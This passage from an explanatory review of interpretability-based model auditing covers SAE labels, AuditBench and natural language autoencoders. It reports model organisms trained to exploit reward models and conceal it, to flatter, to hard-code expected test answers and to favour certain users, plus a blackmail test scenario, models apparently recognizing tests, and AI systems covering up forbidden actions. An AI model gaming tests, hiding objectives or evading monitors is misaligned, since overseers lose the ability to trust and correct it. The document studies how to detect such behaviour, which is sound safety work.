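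| Fuzzing score | $0.007 | $3,100 |
| Simulation score, all tokens at once | $0.04 | $17,000 |
| Simulation score, token by token | $0.19 | $86,000 |
| PRISM, five labels | 9 minutes on one GPU | 7.9 years on one GPU |
| PRISM, scoring | 3 minutes on one GPU | 2.6 years on one GPU |

The cost of writing labels looks too low, because at the price per token implied by the scoring costs, the 40 excerpts alone would cost about $200 for all the neurons. Even so, labels are cheap compared with tests, and choosing excerpts from the whole range instead of the top adds no model calls, so an auditor has little financial reason to use top examples alone.

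Rare features are a bigger obstacle than cost to describing the whole activation range. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the SAE's features fired 200 times or fewer, and half of those never fired. An auditor would need more text to divide the firings of a feature this rare into ten groups.

NeuronLens and the probability method need few or no model calls to describe a unit, but they need labeled texts. Fereidouni and colleagues used 16,000 to 120,000 training examples per dataset. Labeled datasets exist for news topics and emotions, but an auditor looking for an unknown kind of misbehavior won't have one.

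Human judgments across the whole range are even more expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking one label for an image neuron on every picture in a dataset would cost about $600 with three raters per picture. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a single rater would correctly mark about 43 pictures and wrongly mark about 6,500.

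They reduced the cost about 150-fold, to roughly $4 per label. They favored pictures on which the neuron's activation was unusual and a cheap model predicted that the concept was present, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They used Bayes' formula to combine the raters' answers with the cheap model's estimate. In their comparison of methods for image neurons, weighted sums of concepts gave the best descriptions overall.

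### When the unit is the problem

Describing a unit's whole activation range does not make up for choosing the unit badly. For example, an auditor could sample the whole range of a random direction in BERT, write five accurate labels with a range for each, and learn nothing about what BERT uses. Readouts that translate a whole activation into words don't require choosing a unit, but they have their own problems.

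Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of unit mattered much more than the choice of excerpts. They used the same method to label neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The neuron labels had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.53 for detection, barely better than a random label. SAE features from the same model reached 0.81 and 0.83. Tigges and colleagues got much better results for neurons, perhaps partly because their AI agents could run experiments and partly because their test did not cover the whole activation range in the same way.

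Wider sampling also doesn't reveal cases the feature misses, such as "short" for the "starts with S" feature, because it still draws only on text where the feature fires.

Like the "John" neuron, some SAE features are easier to understand from their effects on the model's output than from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its label scored only 0.6 on detection. In the layer they examined, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. So an auditor who gets a poor label from the whole activation range should check how the unit affects the output before dismissing it.

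## Audits of language models that rely on labels and shortlists

A label that describes only half of what a unit does causes little trouble if the auditor tests it before relying on it, so the harm depends on how auditors use labels and shortlists. In most of the audits below, researchers had planted a problem in the model, so they could tell whether the auditor had found it.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

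In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

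Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the three teams succeeded because of the weights or the data.

An auditor can use an SAE to help in such a search by picking a suspicious feature and reading the training passages that activate it most. This is a fairly safe use of top examples, since a document about the biases of reward models is evidence regardless of the feature's label. But the SAE may then be little more than a complicated search engine, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worry in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They cite *Building and evaluating alignment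 auditing agents* (2025), in which Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the human teams' task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left them out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran new agents on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. An auditor with the right data could therefore get the answer without an SAE. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they looked mainly in data from later stages.

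A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on generic text did not reliably help the agents. It gave them features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying cause, reward-model bias. Reading further down the list of features probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the SAE seems to have had no clear feature for it.

### Fifty features per token

A test with one planted objective can't show how useful SAEs are in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them also received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

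The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model, usually had one extra tool, and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, kept the 50 strongest features on each token, and had a language model discard tokens whose features shared no theme. The last step removes noise, but it could also remove a token on which one important feature fired among 49 unrelated ones.

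The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Each had a second model write many varied prompts, and none read activations.

SAEs did help with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. This model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.

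| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) | 14 |
| Many varied openings for the model's reply | 15 |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 15 |

The SAE's shortlist contained features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. This was a useful lead, which the agent followed up by asking the model about AI policy until the bias showed. But the results may overstate how well the SAE and the other tools in the table work, because this model was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools.

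On another model, the shortlist contained a relevant feature and the agents still missed the behavior. When given impossible programming problems, the model wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. One shortlisted SAE feature was about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model cheated on tests. A complete list of features might not have helped, because the label identified only the subject on which the model misbehaved, and the agents still had to guess what it did wrong.

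No tool that read or changed activations helped the agents audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The SAE probably failed because its generic prompts didn't mention Anthropic researchers. If so, no ranking of features on those prompts could have revealed the favoritism. A different tool had the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agents found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

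Some tools made the audits less successful. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make the model more honest, but steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have. The agents pursued these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

Petri, an auditing program, also lowered the success rate, to 30.9%. It tried 106 scenarios on each model, and the agents could read the 50 conversations it scored as most concerning or bizarre. Agents that read the summaries sent the model about a third as many prompts of their own. They got better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong, with 41 successes in 64 runs instead of 17. But they got worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals, with 37 successes instead of 60.

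Petri's shortlist contains conversations, not activations, but it is the clearest sign in these audits that a shortlist can keep agents from pursuing better leads. However, the comparison is only between agents with the tool and agents without it, so the agents with the tool might have done just as badly if they had been given all 106 conversations.

### Neurons chosen from labels and top passages

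Shone and Dunlap's safety tests start with a shortlist. An agent or similarity search chooses a few neurons from hundreds of thousands based on their top passages, labels and output readouts. The readouts give some protection against bad labels. For example, one neuron's readout shows that it adds "John", although its label doesn't mention the name.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is roughly as expected, since a classifier can learn from harmful passages that do not activate a given neuron. Neurons therefore seem most useful when an auditor has no labeled examples yet.

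The neurons' output vectors also steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. This is a useful check on a label, because we would not expect a neuron that only happened to fire on the right text to steer the model in the right direction.

Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviors in finetuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. They used model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately given a problem. Some had backdoors, so they misbehaved only when a trigger appeared. Others had learned to misbehave broadly from narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find the planted behaviors. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that work from the weights.

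Comparing the finetuned model with the base model changes which neurons rank highest. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 9 in both models, while another rises from 1 to 3 after finetuning. Ranking by change puts the second neuron on top, whereas ranking by activation puts the first on top even though finetuning did nothing to it. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a label written for the base model has a reasonable chance of still fitting afterwards.

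Model organisms may make auditing look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a problem that emerged throughout training could be more diffuse. A comparison with the base model would also miss any problem the base model already had.

### Turning a whole activation into text

The other approach is to skip the list of units. In its introduction to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Anthropic notes that SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex output that trained researchers have to interpret. An NLA produces a few short paragraphs instead. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

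1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

If $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, training tries to minimize the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

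$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average.

Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

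This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning.

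### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. The prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to explain this, because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the vodka did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

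The researchers then counted references to languages in five such conversations. The language the model switched to appeared persistently, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they later found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The training data are much better evidence than the descriptions, but the descriptions helped the researchers know what to look for.

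In another test, the model had to do a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who kept only the most alarming description would have been misled. An attribution graph supported the milder reading by showing that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 beforehand and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

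NLAs also suggested that the model sometimes recognized a safety test without saying so. One test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions referred to a scenario constructed to manipulate it.

Nobody can check this directly, because there is no independent record of what the model took the situation to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the signs of recognition rose and fell when they should. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and they changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model toward or away from recognizing a test. When the researchers made the tests more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed as common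 as before. This is good evidence that the NLA tracks something related to recognizing tests, although it doesn't show how strongly the model recognized any one of them.

For these measurements, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to being in a test. This is a winner-take-all rule across tokens. If 1% of the tokens in a long response have such a description, the rule has about a 40% chance of flagging the response. If 0.1% do, the chance is about 5%. With 50 descriptions per response, a grader that wrongly flags one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

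Both kinds of error seem to have occurred. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the researchers found by reading what the model wrote, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even when tokens were next to an explicit statement about being tested, their descriptions sometimes gave no sign of it. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

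### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other specifics. Most false statements were related to the passage.

True statements were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so a better reconstruction did not mean a more truthful description.

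All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Auditors care most about statements that can't be checked this way, such as that a model is trying to mislead a grader. Repetition is weaker support for these statements, because the same mistaken guess could recur on every token.

Interventions can help test descriptions of activations. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, the model gave even numbers when someone asked for an odd one, because its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in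 the description produced more odd answers than a random change to the activation did. This second result is fragile because small details of the prompt could change the model's behavior, and the effect did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### Whether a paragraph is also a shortlist

An NLA description is much richer than the name of a single feature, but it still loses information. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. If a concept accounts for 2% of the variance, a verbalizer that never mentions it lowers the FVE by only about 0.02. The researchers first rescale every activation to the same length, so a description can't show how strong the activation was overall.

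The format also resembles a list of top features. The summaries used at the start of training list the four or five features most important for predicting the next word, and the last feature must describe the end of the text. The verbalizer's instructions also specify four or five snippets. Such a list could easily omit a hidden objective that barely affects the next word. When the researchers compressed finished descriptions to two or three sentences, the reconstruction became substantially worse, so summarizing the descriptions for an auditor would lose still more information.

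Auditors will probably need a shortlist, though. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token in anything much longer. Someone has to choose which tokens to describe and which descriptions to read, and either choice can leave out important information.

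The results also depend on the layer. On the model with the hidden reward-model objective, an NLA trained just before the middle layer produced references to reward-model bias, and sometimes to the Oxford study by name. An NLA trained two thirds of the way through the model produced references to specific biases but not to reward models. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, but an auditor facing an unknown problem would not have that information.

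### NLAs on the auditing benchmark

With the NLA at the earlier layer, agents could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found this described as a known reward-model bias in several of them. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search already worked well and the NLA was almost a distraction.

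This is an advantage over the SAE, which identified only the individual biases. The NLA's training text contained no synthetic documents either, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from them. Starting from a copy seems fair, since an auditor of a real model could do the same. The scoring is a greater concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rule because it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The change makes sense for this task, but it also favors tools like the NLA.

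NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviors that agents found. They mainly helped the agents explain behaviors they had already seen.

### Finding leads and certifying absence

These cases support using shortlists and descriptions to find leads. A few features led an agent to ask about AI regulation, and a few descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. In both cases, a wrong lead would have wasted some time, and the auditor had another way to check it.

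An auditor who finds nothing and concludes that the model is safe needs much stronger evidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden problem, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor's method finds such problems 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 30%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 44%. Lowering it to 5% would require a method that finds the problem about 95% of the time.

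Even these figures are generous, because AuditBench counts a run as a success if only one of its ten guesses is correct. That standard is reasonable for a list of leads but too lenient for a verdict.

Repeating the audit helps only if the method doesn't miss the same thing every time. If misses were independent, four runs with a 58% success rate would all fail only about 3% of the time. But if the prompts never mention Anthropic researchers, rerunning the audit on them would never reveal favoritism toward those researchers. SAE features can have similar blind spots. In Tian and colleagues' test, some well-labeled features missed at least half of the similar text.

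None of these studies directly measured how often a winner-take-all summary leads an auditor to the wrong conclusion. That would require giving some auditors only the strongest features or descriptions and others a fuller account of the same activations. AuditBench compares agents with and without each tool, so its small overall effect for SAEs could mean that the shortlists rarely mattered or that good and bad leads canceled out. In most of the misses and false leads described above, the shortlist was only one of several possible causes.

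### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on fully explaining how models compute, and more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two reasons that bear on audits. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators increasingly need to find out what drove a model's decision.

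Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because output may reveal less. The team is working on ways to catch misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes.
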